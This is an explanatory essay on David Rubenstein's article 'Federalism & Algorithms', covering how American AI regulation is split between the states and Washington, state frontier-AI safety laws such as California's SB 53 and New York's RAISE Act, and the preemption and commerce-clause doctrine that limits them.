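# David S. Rubenstein's "Federalism & Algorithms" and the division of AI regulation between the states and Washington

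## What is the article, and what was it written in answer to?

*Federalism & Algorithms* is a 2025 article in the *Arizona Law Review* by David S. Rubenstein, a professor of constitutional law at Washburn University School of Law in Kansas. Rubenstein argues that the American states should be free to regulate artificial intelligence while the country disagrees about the goals of AI policy. He grants that a single national policy is appealing in some ways, but says it needs a shared view of what to optimize for, and "as a nation, we are nowhere close." Until that changes, he prefers an arrangement in which no one institution controls the outcome. He argues that states have the authority to regulate AI and good reasons to use it, though he does not promise that they will regulate well.

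Rubenstein calls his subject AI federalism, meaning the division of power over AI policy between the federal government and the states, and the conflict and cooperation that result. He presented drafts at a conference of constitutional law scholars in 2024 and at a scholars' roundtable on AI in 2025. His footnotes run to October 2025, so the article describes the law as of that autumn. The journal's page for *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) lists more than 4,100 downloads.

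Rubenstein, who also directs Washburn's Robert Dole Center for Law and Government, had written about both federalism and AI before. In "Delegating Supremacy?" he examined whether Congress may delegate to federal agencies its power to override state law. He returned to the subject in "The Paradox of Administrative Preemption", which covers the constitutional problem with letting agencies, which do not legislate, displace state law. "Acquiring Ethical AI" (2021) is about the government's purchase of AI systems, and he repeats its point here that managing AI risk always involves value judgments as well as engineering. He has also studied how far states can hold federal contractors to state law, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Federal Contractors and State Law*.

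### The legal minimum

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, but the states need no such grant to make laws for the health, safety and well-being of their residents. American lawyers call this general authority the police power, and Rubenstein thinks most AI regulation falls comfortably within it.

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law superior to state law, and preemption is the displacement of state law that results. Much of the article rests on the converse. Federal law can preempt state law, but the absence of federal law cannot, so a state need not wait for Congress to move first. (Courts do enforce some limits even when Congress is silent, chiefly to protect interstate commerce.)

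"Federal policy" covers instruments of very different force, and a reader who treats them alike will misjudge how much federal AI law there is.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Force against a private company | What it takes to undo | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Binding | Another statute | Take It Down Act (2025), on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes |
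| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that Congress gave it | Binding | Usually a new rulemaking, with public comment | Federal Trade Commission rule on impersonation of governments and businesses (2024) |
| Agency guidance | A federal agency | Advisory, though companies often heed it as a sign of enforcement plans | Withdrawal, with little or no procedure | AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
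| Executive order | The President, instructing federal officials | None without support in a statute or the Constitution | An order from a later President | President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 on AI (2023) |

A President ordinarily cannot override state law by executive order. The legal research group LawAI made this point in a commentary on a draft order directed at state AI laws, adding that Congress can preempt some of those laws through legislation.

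### Congress and the states, by the numbers

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 put AI on legislatures' agendas. The 118th Congress (2023–2024) considered more than 120 AI bills and held more than 100 hearings on AI, but passed no law regulating it in the private market. Congress did fund research, set up task forces and train federal employees, though Rubenstein remarks that it is easier for a government to govern itself than to regulate the market. The next Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. Rubenstein treats the act as typical of Congress, which he expects to act at the margins, where the harm is plain and the rules place little burden on AI developers.

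State legislators considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone and enacted more than 100.

Those totals overstate the contrast between the states and Congress. By Rubenstein's account, most of the state measures also deal with government uses of AI, research money, task forces and job retraining. A survey of state bills, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, likewise found that most state activity does not affect how companies build AI systems. The states differ from Congress in their other measures, which regulate private companies. Utah requires companies in regulated industries such as finance and health care to disclose their use of chatbots. New York requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Illinois legislated against discriminatory algorithms in hiring, and California requires the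 largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Colorado went furthest in 2024, with a statute that covered "high-risk" AI across many sectors and imposed a duty of reasonable care against discrimination.

Political deepfakes, AI-generated images or recordings of politicians doing or saying things they never did or said, are one example of the gap. Bipartisan bills in Congress failed when Republican leaders objected that they would censor political speech, and the Federal Election Commission considered the problem but dropped it. At least 20 states had laws on political deepfakes in place for the 2024 elections. Those laws differed on penalties, who could sue and whether satire was exempt. A federal court soon blocked California's on free speech grounds.

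### Why so little came from Washington

Rubenstein's explanation begins with procedure. A bill must pass both chambers of Congress and go to the President, and a determined minority can kill it at points along the way that political scientists call vetogates. The Senate filibuster is the best known. State legislatures have fewer vetogates.

Rubenstein puts more weight on the industry's resistance than on gridlock. He cites the precedent of data privacy, where Congress has tried and failed for at least a decade to pass a comprehensive law, despite overwhelming public support. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed these efforts. The precedent is a good one, but the Chamber's published privacy principles did call for a federal statute, one that would preempt state laws and would not let individuals sue. Business groups fought over the terms of national regulation,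 including whether states could go further.

Presidents can act without Congress, which Rubenstein thinks takes some pressure off legislators, but the results do not last. Biden's Executive Order 14,110 gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on safety, equity and civil rights. President Trump rescinded it in the first week of his second term, replaced it with an order devoted to American "AI dominance," and had agencies withdraw much of the guidance issued under Biden. Even while it was in force, the Biden order required little of private companies. The closest it came to a mandate was requiring developers of the most powerful models to report information they had already agreed to share. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it harder for agencies to extend old statutes to new technology.

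Some of the federal "reluctance" Rubenstein describes is a policy choice by an administration that regards AI regulation as a mistake and says so in its orders. His account does not distinguish that choice from an inability to act. The distinction matters less for his purposes than it might seem, because neither a stalled Congress nor a deregulating President preempts state law by that fact alone.

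### The position in 2026

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes American law as of October 2026 much as Rubenstein did a year earlier. It characterizes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, and attributes the binding rules to the states and to sectoral regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. As Rubenstein records, the states kept legislating through 2025. California passed its law on safety frameworks that year, and Illinois barred chatbots from making therapeutic decisions on their own.

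The federal government's attitude to those laws has changed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI regulation for ten years (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). In December 2025, after the article was finished, President Trump issued an order with a similar aim. It made certain federal funds depend on a state's AI statutes and called for a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the plan relied on lawsuits rather than a new act of Congress.

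The article's account of Colorado's statute, its leading example of a comprehensive state law, is now out of date. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, the company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement altogether. By June, Colorado's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement. By October, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the remaining duty was disclosure.

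### Who decides

Before he turns to federalism, Rubenstein considers what to regulate, how and when, and none of these questions has an obvious answer. A statute needs a definition of AI to establish which systems a company must audit or license, but experts do not agree on one. Regulators can sort systems by risk or start from individual rights, and can write rules for one sector or for all. On timing, Rubenstein cites the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well, but by the time the harms are clear, the technology may be too deeply embedded in products and businesses to change.

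He then argues that a further question, who decides, is arguably the most important, because the answer shapes all the others. Different institutions would respond to the same problem with rules that differ in content, in how quickly they are made and in how long they last. Congress speaks for the whole country but moves slowly, and its statutes are hard to undo. A President acts fast and answers to a national electorate, but the next President can reverse the policy. Agencies have expertise, but they are not elected and have only the power Congress gives them. State legislatures face fewer obstacles, and in 2025 one party held the governorship and both chambers in 38 states. Many states also let citizens legislate directly by ballot, which the federal system does not allow. Judges decide how older law, such as negligence, applies to harm caused by AI.

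The fate of the Colorado model in other states supports his argument, with a complication. Connecticut's Senate passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont stopped it by threatening a veto. Virginia's legislature passed one in 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it as a burden on startups. So it did matter who decided, but the decision came down to the governor, and Connecticut's governor belonged to the same party that ran the legislature. Party control of a state is therefore a weaker guide to its AI policy than the figure of 38 suggests.

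Rubenstein sketches three patterns that the relationship between the federal and state governments might take. In AI federalism by default, Congress does little, states fill the gap and courts settle the conflicts. In AI federalism by design, Congress deliberately assigns roles to each. Dynamic AI federalism, the one he favors, is a mixture in which both levels regulate, clash, learn from each other and revise. He expects the default pattern to prevail for the foreseeable future.

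### How new was it?

Rubenstein offers the article as the "inaugural study" of AI federalism, and the Center for the Study of Federalism repeats the phrase in *AI Federalism*, a short notice of the article. He names two predecessors in a footnote and calls such work mostly orthogonal to his own concerns. That seems right for Fahey's *Data Federalism* (2022), which is about the data that federal, state and local governments share with one another and the bargaining power that comes with it, not the regulation of AI companies.

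The other predecessor, Squitieri's *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age* (2021), is closer to Rubenstein's article. Squitieri reviewed a book by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on robots and professional work, and championed the states as a counterweight to federal AI policy in the labor market. He also argued that a mistaken rule does less damage when one state tries it first than when the whole nation adopts it, and that states can fit rules to local conditions. Both are standard arguments for federalism, and Rubenstein makes similar ones. But Squitieri's piece is a twenty-page book review that predates ChatGPT and the recent Supreme Court decisions on agency power and interstate commerce.

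Others had also written about parts of this topic. *AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021) had already used that label for a study of 40 AI policy documents from Germany's sixteen states. Mallinson's *Future of AI Is in the States* drew on federalism research to argue that state experiments would largely drive American AI policy. In February 2025, Kohler's *Technology Federalism* described states as "regulators of first resort" on AI, though Rubenstein had by then been presenting drafts for some time. Rubenstein's claim to be first is sound if it means the first full-length treatment of American constitutional doctrine as it applies to AI after ChatGPT, but too broad if it means the first work on AI federalism.

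### Who has cited it

Few works appear to cite the article so far. The clear scholarly example is *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), by Mei and Broyde, two legal scholars at Emory University, who cited the article before it was published. They use it to support two claims. The first is that, without a federal statute, companies operating nationally face a patchwork of differing state AI laws. The second is that federal law offers little protection against political deepfakes, while at least 20 states have passed laws on them with differing penalties and means of enforcement.

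Mei and Broyde cite "Federalism & Algorithms" to disagree with it. They argue that scholars of American AI federalism praise state experiments but skip the prior question of who authorized automated systems to decide on welfare, housing or immigration status. Their own answer draws on early modern Protestant political thought, in which power is legitimate only if the governed have agreed to it. Their criticism is only partly fair to Rubenstein. He uses "who decides" to ask which public institution should write the rules for AI, and he says explicitly that the choice affects the rules' legitimacy. But Mei and Broyde are asking who gave the machines, and the officials who rely on them, any authority to rule. Giving a state every power Rubenstein claims for it would not necessarily answer that question.

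## Is a patchwork of state AI laws worth its costs?

Rubenstein's case for state regulation begins with the argument that when the country is evenly split on an AI rule, state laws can satisfy more people than a national law. If two states have equal populations, and 70% of residents favor a strict rule in one while 70% oppose it in the other, a single rule satisfies half of the people, but separate rules satisfy 70%. This advantage depends on each state's rule applying only within that state. If companies follow the strict state's rule everywhere, the figure falls back to half, and people in the second state live under a rule they never voted on.

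He also argues that states learn faster. They can try different rules at the same time, find out which ones work and who pays for them, and revise in small steps. Companies and their critics have to argue over details when a state bill has a real chance of passing, but not when a bill is stalled in Congress. When one level of government does too little or goes too far, the other can correct it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes another piece by Rubenstein, which says decentralization is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Regulatory capture means an industry's control over its own regulators.

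Rubenstein concedes several drawbacks. National companies must follow several sets of rules, and startups may suffer most because large firms can better afford the lawyers. Protection is uneven, since some states have the money and expertise for serious oversight and others do not. He adds in a footnote that the strictest state may set the national standard, in which case the laboratories of democracy "begin to look more like a single lab with multiple locations."

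### California's two attempts

Rubenstein's main example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have covered frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, that took more than 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more. They could have been liable if such harm occurred. Companies renting out computing power would have had to check their customers' identities.

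OpenAI and other developers replied that AI safety was a national security matter that Washington should handle. Some of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Wiener answered that the state should act because Congress was gridlocked. Rubenstein considers the fight itself useful because it showed that companies that had welcomed oversight in congressional hearings would oppose an actual bill.

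Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He accepted that California might have to act alone, but he thought the bill was premature and objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. The study he commissioned, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Reuel, Spence and colleagues (2025), favored transparency, outside evaluation of models and whistleblower protections.

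A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill's duty of care with disclosure requirements. Developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's complaint about size, since it also applies only to very large models, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, legislators considered letting the attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers, then dropped the idea.

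Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with California's law by publishing a framework admitting it does almost nothing about these risks. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve coauthors defend the law as a way to gather evidence. Acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 starts by requiring companies to disclose what they do. This approach is reasonable if a later law uses the evidence. A year after SB 53 was signed, California was still working out how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

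### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required reasonable safety protocols, and an early version also required outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. *The New Frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this an example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as based on the California and New York laws, with an added requirement for annual independent audits.

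SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York opened a registration portal on November 10, and developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. The following comparison of the main provisions draws largely on CSIS's account.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
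|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
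| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still differ in other ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York's regulators can also write further rules, so the two laws may diverge again.

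California, New York and Illinois each let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own if state officials find it at least roughly as strict. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits.

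### What did the states learn?

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer predicted in Lawfare in May 2025 that if a handful of states copied the RAISE Act, AI companies would soon need different auditors in different states, each applying different metrics. So far that has not happened. New York dropped its audit requirement, and Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits, though a pending Michigan bill would also require them.

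The state laws on frontier AI are closer to one template with local edits than to a patchwork. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the pattern as a de facto national standard under the name "reverse federalism".

States had little or no time to learn from one another's results. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act before California's SB 53 took effect, and Illinois legislators had only a few months of California's experience to go on. Lawmakers did learn which provisions could pass. CSIS concludes that the strictest versions failed and that versions resembling existing industry practice became law. This poses a problem for Rubenstein's claim about capture, because both the California and New York bills lost their provisions for outside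 audits amid industry opposition.

The effects of each state's law on frontier developers will be hard to separate because the same few companies will have to obey all three laws at once. If their safety practices improve, it will be hard to tell whether Illinois's audits or New York's shorter deadline was responsible. States also need a secure way to share what companies tell them in confidence. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already use.

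Scholars doubted that states serve as policy laboratories well before these laws were passed. In "The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy" (2022), Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken argue that state governments often lack the resources and incentives to experiment, and that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the experimenting. Jacob Grumbach argues in *Laboratories Against Democracy* (2022) that national parties have eroded the states' independence.

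Rubenstein largely accepts this and uses it against the industry. He says national coalitions treat states as staging grounds and lawmakers share model bills, so companies are unlikely to face fifty unrelated sets of rules. He points to a working group of more than 200 legislators from over 45 states. This answers the objection about cost well but weakens his argument about experiments, because states try fewer different rules as they coordinate more closely.

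### Political deepfakes

State laws on political deepfakes differ far more. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counted 25 states with such laws by May 2025. Texas's law applies for 30 days before an election, and Colorado's for 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. Many of the state laws, but not all, require proof of malicious intent.

Rubenstein thinks this variety is useful because nobody knows how far the First Amendment lets a state regulate AI, and courts can settle that only when there is a law to challenge. Reilly Stephens, a lawyer at the Liberty Justice Center, makes a similar argument in *AI Innovation During a New Era of Federalism*, adding that even a bad law can lead to a good precedent when a court strikes it down.

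California's AB 2839 has been one test. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked the law, calling most of it "a blunt tool that hinders humorous expression". In August 2025 he struck it down and also ruled that a companion law, AB 2655, conflicted with section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. These rulings are the kind of answers Rubenstein hoped for, but they mostly concern what a state may not do, and they do not settle whether narrower laws elsewhere will survive. Learning this way also leaves people who make political satire guessing whether they are breaking the law until a court rules.

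### Friction as a benefit

Rubenstein defends spillovers, the effects of one state's law on people elsewhere, which critics usually treat as a defect. He borrows the defense from Heather Gerken and Ari Holtzblatt's "The Political Safeguards of Horizontal Federalism" (2014). A useful protection can spread, he argues, as when a company that has to assess an AI system's impact for Colorado improves the product for everyone. People who live under another state's rule also learn whether they can tolerate it. Most important for his theory, the annoyance of spillovers gives companies a reason to make concessions in Congress. He expects any major program shared between Washington and the states to grow out of such friction. Whether the Constitution permits spillovers is a separate question.

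The evidence for that last claim is mixed. By mid-2026 a bill in Congress combined safety rules for frontier AI with sweeping preemption of state law, which looks like the start of the bargain Rubenstein predicted. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyber capabilities. Fear of the technology may therefore have done more to change that mood than irritation with the states.

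Data privacy, Rubenstein's favorite precedent, also suggests that friction from differing state laws can push companies to negotiate over a federal law while making agreement harder to reach. He explained on a podcast in 2024 that once states had their own privacy laws, they would not accept a weaker federal one, and disagreement over preemption helped defeat the most recent bill.

Rubenstein takes a related idea from Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, "uncooperative federalism", in which states resist federal policy from inside the programs they help to run. Washington depends on those states to carry out its policy, so it cannot easily ignore them. If a state found federal standards for AI sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) impractical, its difficulties could prompt Washington to revise them. For now this is mostly a forecast, since Congress has not created a comprehensive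 AI program for states to resist.

Rubenstein also expects states to preserve a former President's policies in their own law. For example, most state frontier bills take their computing threshold from President Biden's rescinded order on AI, according to CSIS.

### The case for a national market

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the broadest case against state regulation. Software reaches every state at once. The institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* warns of a country in which "California bits" and "New York bits" fall under different rules, with digital borders between them. Even if every state law were sensible, a company selling nationally would have to study them all, then either build different versions of its product or follow the strictest law.

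In his testimony at the 2025 hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer notes that Congress has preempted state rules before, on aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. He also credits uniform national policy in the late 1990s with helping the internet grow. His strongest support comes from a Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who asked Congress to preempt laws like his own state's because they would be complex to comply with.

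Rubenstein replies that the industry partly caused the patchwork by lobbying against national rules, which left regulation to the states. That is a fair criticism of large technology companies, but it doesn't help a startup that never lobbied and still has to pay for legal advice.

It is unclear how much such a company pays, because independent measurements are hard to find. The large figures come from organizations that want a single federal rule. CCIA, a technology trade association, has advertised a "$600 billion" gain from preempting state AI laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in 2022 that fifty state privacy laws could cost $1 trillion more than one federal law. Rubenstein cites a law firm's account of an insurance company that abandoned an AI underwriting tool because three states' rules conflicted. The example is useful, but one company's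 experience cannot establish the cost to the economy.

Better figures will take time, because only California's frontier law, of the three passed, is in force, and Colorado's act never took effect in its original form. The frontier laws should cost small firms little because of the revenue threshold. Thierer's objection is stronger against laws on the many ways businesses use AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) draws the same contrast, saying that the RAISE Act matches existing rules, while some people fear a patchwork on subjects from algorithmic discrimination to child safety.

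### Models and uses

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein propose a different division, in which Congress would regulate AI models themselves and states would remain free to regulate how people use AI within their borders. Ball has since joined OpenAI, and the page for Rozenshtein and Frazier's podcast, *Scaling Laws*, now lists Rozenshtein at Anthropic.

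Ball, Frazier and colleagues (2024) debated Rubenstein in a *Lawfare Daily* episode on July 5, 2024. Rubenstein's footnote dates the episode to 2025, but the speakers discuss SB 1047 as a pending bill.

Rozenshtein compared the bill with California's limits on car emissions. Those limits also affect the whole industry, but the state has a clear local interest because the smog is in Los Angeles. A catastrophic biological weapon would threaten everyone, and he saw no distinctly Californian interest in preventing one. He said that how much risk to accept in return for how much progress is a question of values that the whole country should decide, even if it decides to pass no safety law. Ball added that regulators rarely hear about the inventions their rules prevent, and gave delayed cancer cures as an example. But he thought state experiments on subjects such as deepfakes gave the United States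 an advantage over China.

Rubenstein answered that California did have a stake, because the major AI companies are there and the damage the bill described would occur there. He called the line between models and uses "very fuzzy" and doubted that the public would let Congress forbid state safety laws without replacing them. He said the debate was happening only because California might pass the bill. Rozenshtein countered that if a state bill draws the whole world into the debate, its main effects are probably outside the state, so Congress should decide.

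Rozenshtein's argument in that exchange is stronger in principle, because most of the people SB 1047 would have affected could not vote for California's legislators. But his solution depends on Congress, which has been slow to act, and he was willing to accept having no safety law at all as a result. His objection also applies less to the laws that passed, because disclosure rules let developers decide how much risk to take, and anyone in any state can read the published frameworks. It would apply fully to a state law that revived SB 1047's duty of care.

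## What limits a state AI law when Congress has not acted?

Under AI federalism by default, the courts decide how far states can go. A court would first ask whether an existing federal statute displaces the state's law, then whether a federal agency's rule does. If neither does, the law must still comply with the Dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. Any state AI law must also respect individual rights such as free speech.

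### Statutes older than the technology

Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute. Courts also infer preemption when a company could not obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose. In every case, courts look for what Congress intended. They have some discretion in judging whether a state law frustrates a federal purpose, because they must decide how much tension between the two is too much.

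The Supreme Court has often told judges to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless that purpose is clear, which in principle favors the states. Rubenstein warns that courts apply this presumption erratically. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court said the presumption applied even when a statute had an express preemption clause, but it declined to apply the presumption to a statute with such a clause in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016).

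The presumption tends to be stronger when the subject is a traditional state concern, but AI is hard to classify that way. A state could restrict facial recognition to protect privacy, protect consumers or prevent discrimination. California's SB 1047 was meant to keep Californians safe, a traditional state purpose, but it would have regulated models of national importance.

An older federal statute can limit a state AI law. Section 230, the 1996 statute on online platforms, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it expressly preempts inconsistent state law. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a state-law claim that TikTok had negligently recommended a dangerous video through its algorithm, because the court considered the recommendation TikTok's own conduct. Federal appeals courts in New York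 and San Francisco had earlier called such algorithms "neutral tools" and given the platforms full immunity. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but resolved the case on other grounds. Section 230 could therefore block a state law on recommendation algorithms in California but not an identical law in Pennsylvania.

Whether section 230 limits state regulation of chatbots depends on whose content a chatbot's answer is, which Rubenstein describes as unresolved. If the answer is the company's own content, section 230 does not protect the company or stop a state from regulating the answer. If it counts as information that somebody else provided, the company may be immune. The 2025 ruling against California's AB 2655 involved an easier case for preemption, because that law put duties on platforms that carried other people's deepfakes.

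### When an agency's rule counts

A federal agency can preempt state law if Congress has given it the power to do so, but the agency's action must be valid and must be law. Advisory documents such as the federal AI Risk Management Framework are not law, and executive orders generally are not either. Rubenstein reasons that an agency could otherwise bind states with a policy that does not bind any company.

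Agencies also now find it harder to write valid rules. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges must now determine the statute's best reading themselves, although they may give weight to an agency's experience. Congress can still expressly leave details to an agency.

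The major questions doctrine, which the Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), adds a second obstacle. An agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized what it did. Courts judge that significance partly by looking at whether the agency has used such a power before.

Rubenstein thinks agency rules on AI would be easy to challenge in court. Opponents could cite the many AI bills in Congress to show that the subject is politically significant, much as the Supreme Court cited 80 bills on student loan forgiveness when it struck down President Biden's loan plan in 2023. An agency regulating AI for the first time would appear to be claiming a new power. Because businesses in many sectors use the same AI systems, even a narrow rule could have wide economic effects. Few older statutes clearly authorize agencies to regulate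 AI.

Rubenstein's argument is weaker where Congress has already put an agency in charge of a product. The Food and Drug Administration has explicit authority over medical devices, including those that use AI, and the device statute expressly preempts some state requirements. Elsewhere, when a court strikes down an agency rule, it removes one possible source of preemption.

*Loper Bright* also reduces the weight of an agency's opinion about what a statute preempts. Arkansas, for example, gives people intellectual property rights in some AI-generated material, while the U.S. Copyright Office interprets federal copyright law as not protecting such material. A company arguing that federal law overrides the Arkansas statute could cite the Copyright Office, but a judge would have to interpret the Copyright Act independently.

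### Defeating a federal rule

Rubenstein illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical. An agency requires companies that use high-risk AI to test it for safety. The industry sues, arguing that the agency exceeded its authority, and wins. Companies no longer have to follow the federal rule, but they may now face more expensive state testing laws that the rule might have displaced. The agency cannot help them by issuing a similar rule, because the court has held that it lacks the power to do so, and only Congress can grant that power.

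A similar dispute arose over broadband in the Second Circuit's *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024). New York had required internet providers to offer cheap service to low-income families. The providers argued that a 2018 order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) preempted the state's law. The court rejected that argument. The order had reclassified broadband in a way that gave up the FCC's authority over prices, and the court held that an agency cannot keep states out of an area it has no power to regulate.

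Several of the companies had lobbied for the reclassification. In a passage reproduced by Stanford CIS (2024), the court refused to "save them from the foreseeable legal consequences of their own strategic decisions." According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds N.Y. Law Setting Retail Internet Rates*, one of the three judges, Richard Sullivan, disagreed, because he thought federal law preempted New York's statute and the court had no jurisdiction over the appeal.

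Whether the industry made a mistake in the hypothetical depends on whether the federal rule would have allowed stricter state laws. If the agency had set only a minimum, companies would have had to obey those stricter laws anyway. They might also sensibly prefer the chance that a few states will act to the certainty of a national mandate. Rubenstein's point holds if the federal rule would have barred stricter state laws.

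### Can a decision not to regulate preempt?

U.S. Supreme Court decisions mostly support Rubenstein's principle that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law. In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Court let Arkansas regulate the wholesale rates of a rural power cooperative. The Federal Power Commission had decided in 1967 that it had no jurisdiction over such rates, but it had concluded only that the matter belonged to a different federal agency, not that nobody should regulate the rates.

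The U.S. Supreme Court considered a question closer to the AI debate in *Puerto Rico v. ISLA Petroleum* (1988). Congress had authorized controls on oil prices in 1973 and later let them lapse. When Puerto Rico introduced its own controls, oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market. The Court rejected the argument because no federal statute still in force expressed that choice. But it recognized an exception when Congress regulates a field and deliberately leaves part of it unregulated, since that decision can preempt state law. The standard example comes from labor law. In *Machinists v. Wisconsin* (1976), the Court stopped a state from punishing workers who refused overtime during a contract dispute, because Congress had meant to leave such tactics to the bargaining strength of the two sides.

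So the principle holds when Congress has simply not acted, but it may not hold when Congress has deliberately left a gap in a regulatory scheme. This exception is of little use to AI companies now, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. It could become important if Congress regulated only the largest models and said nothing about the rest. Companies with smaller models would then argue that Congress meant to leave them unregulated.

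### What the pork case decided

California's Proposition 12 bans pork sales in the state if the pigs were kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the initial cost falls on producers elsewhere. After failing to get a uniform rule from Congress, the producers sued under the Dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

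The producers first argued that a state may not control commerce beyond its borders, even with a law that treats local and outside firms alike. Older cases gave them some support. In 1989 the Court had called a law's practical effect on conduct in other states the critical question, and in 1997 a federal judge in New York used similar reasoning to strike down a state law on obscene material online. Applied consistently, that reasoning would have endangered most state regulation of the internet and AI.

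All nine justices rejected the producers' rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older cases were about protectionism, and that "many (maybe most) state laws" affect behavior elsewhere. The limits on a state's reach come from other parts of the Constitution, such as the guarantee of due process.

The producers' second argument relied on a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The legal scholar Denning, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and the Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), both describe the justices' unusual split on this argument.

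| Justices | Should courts weigh burdens against benefits? | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the law |
| Barrett | Only if the two are comparable, and here they were not | Yes | Uphold the law |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |

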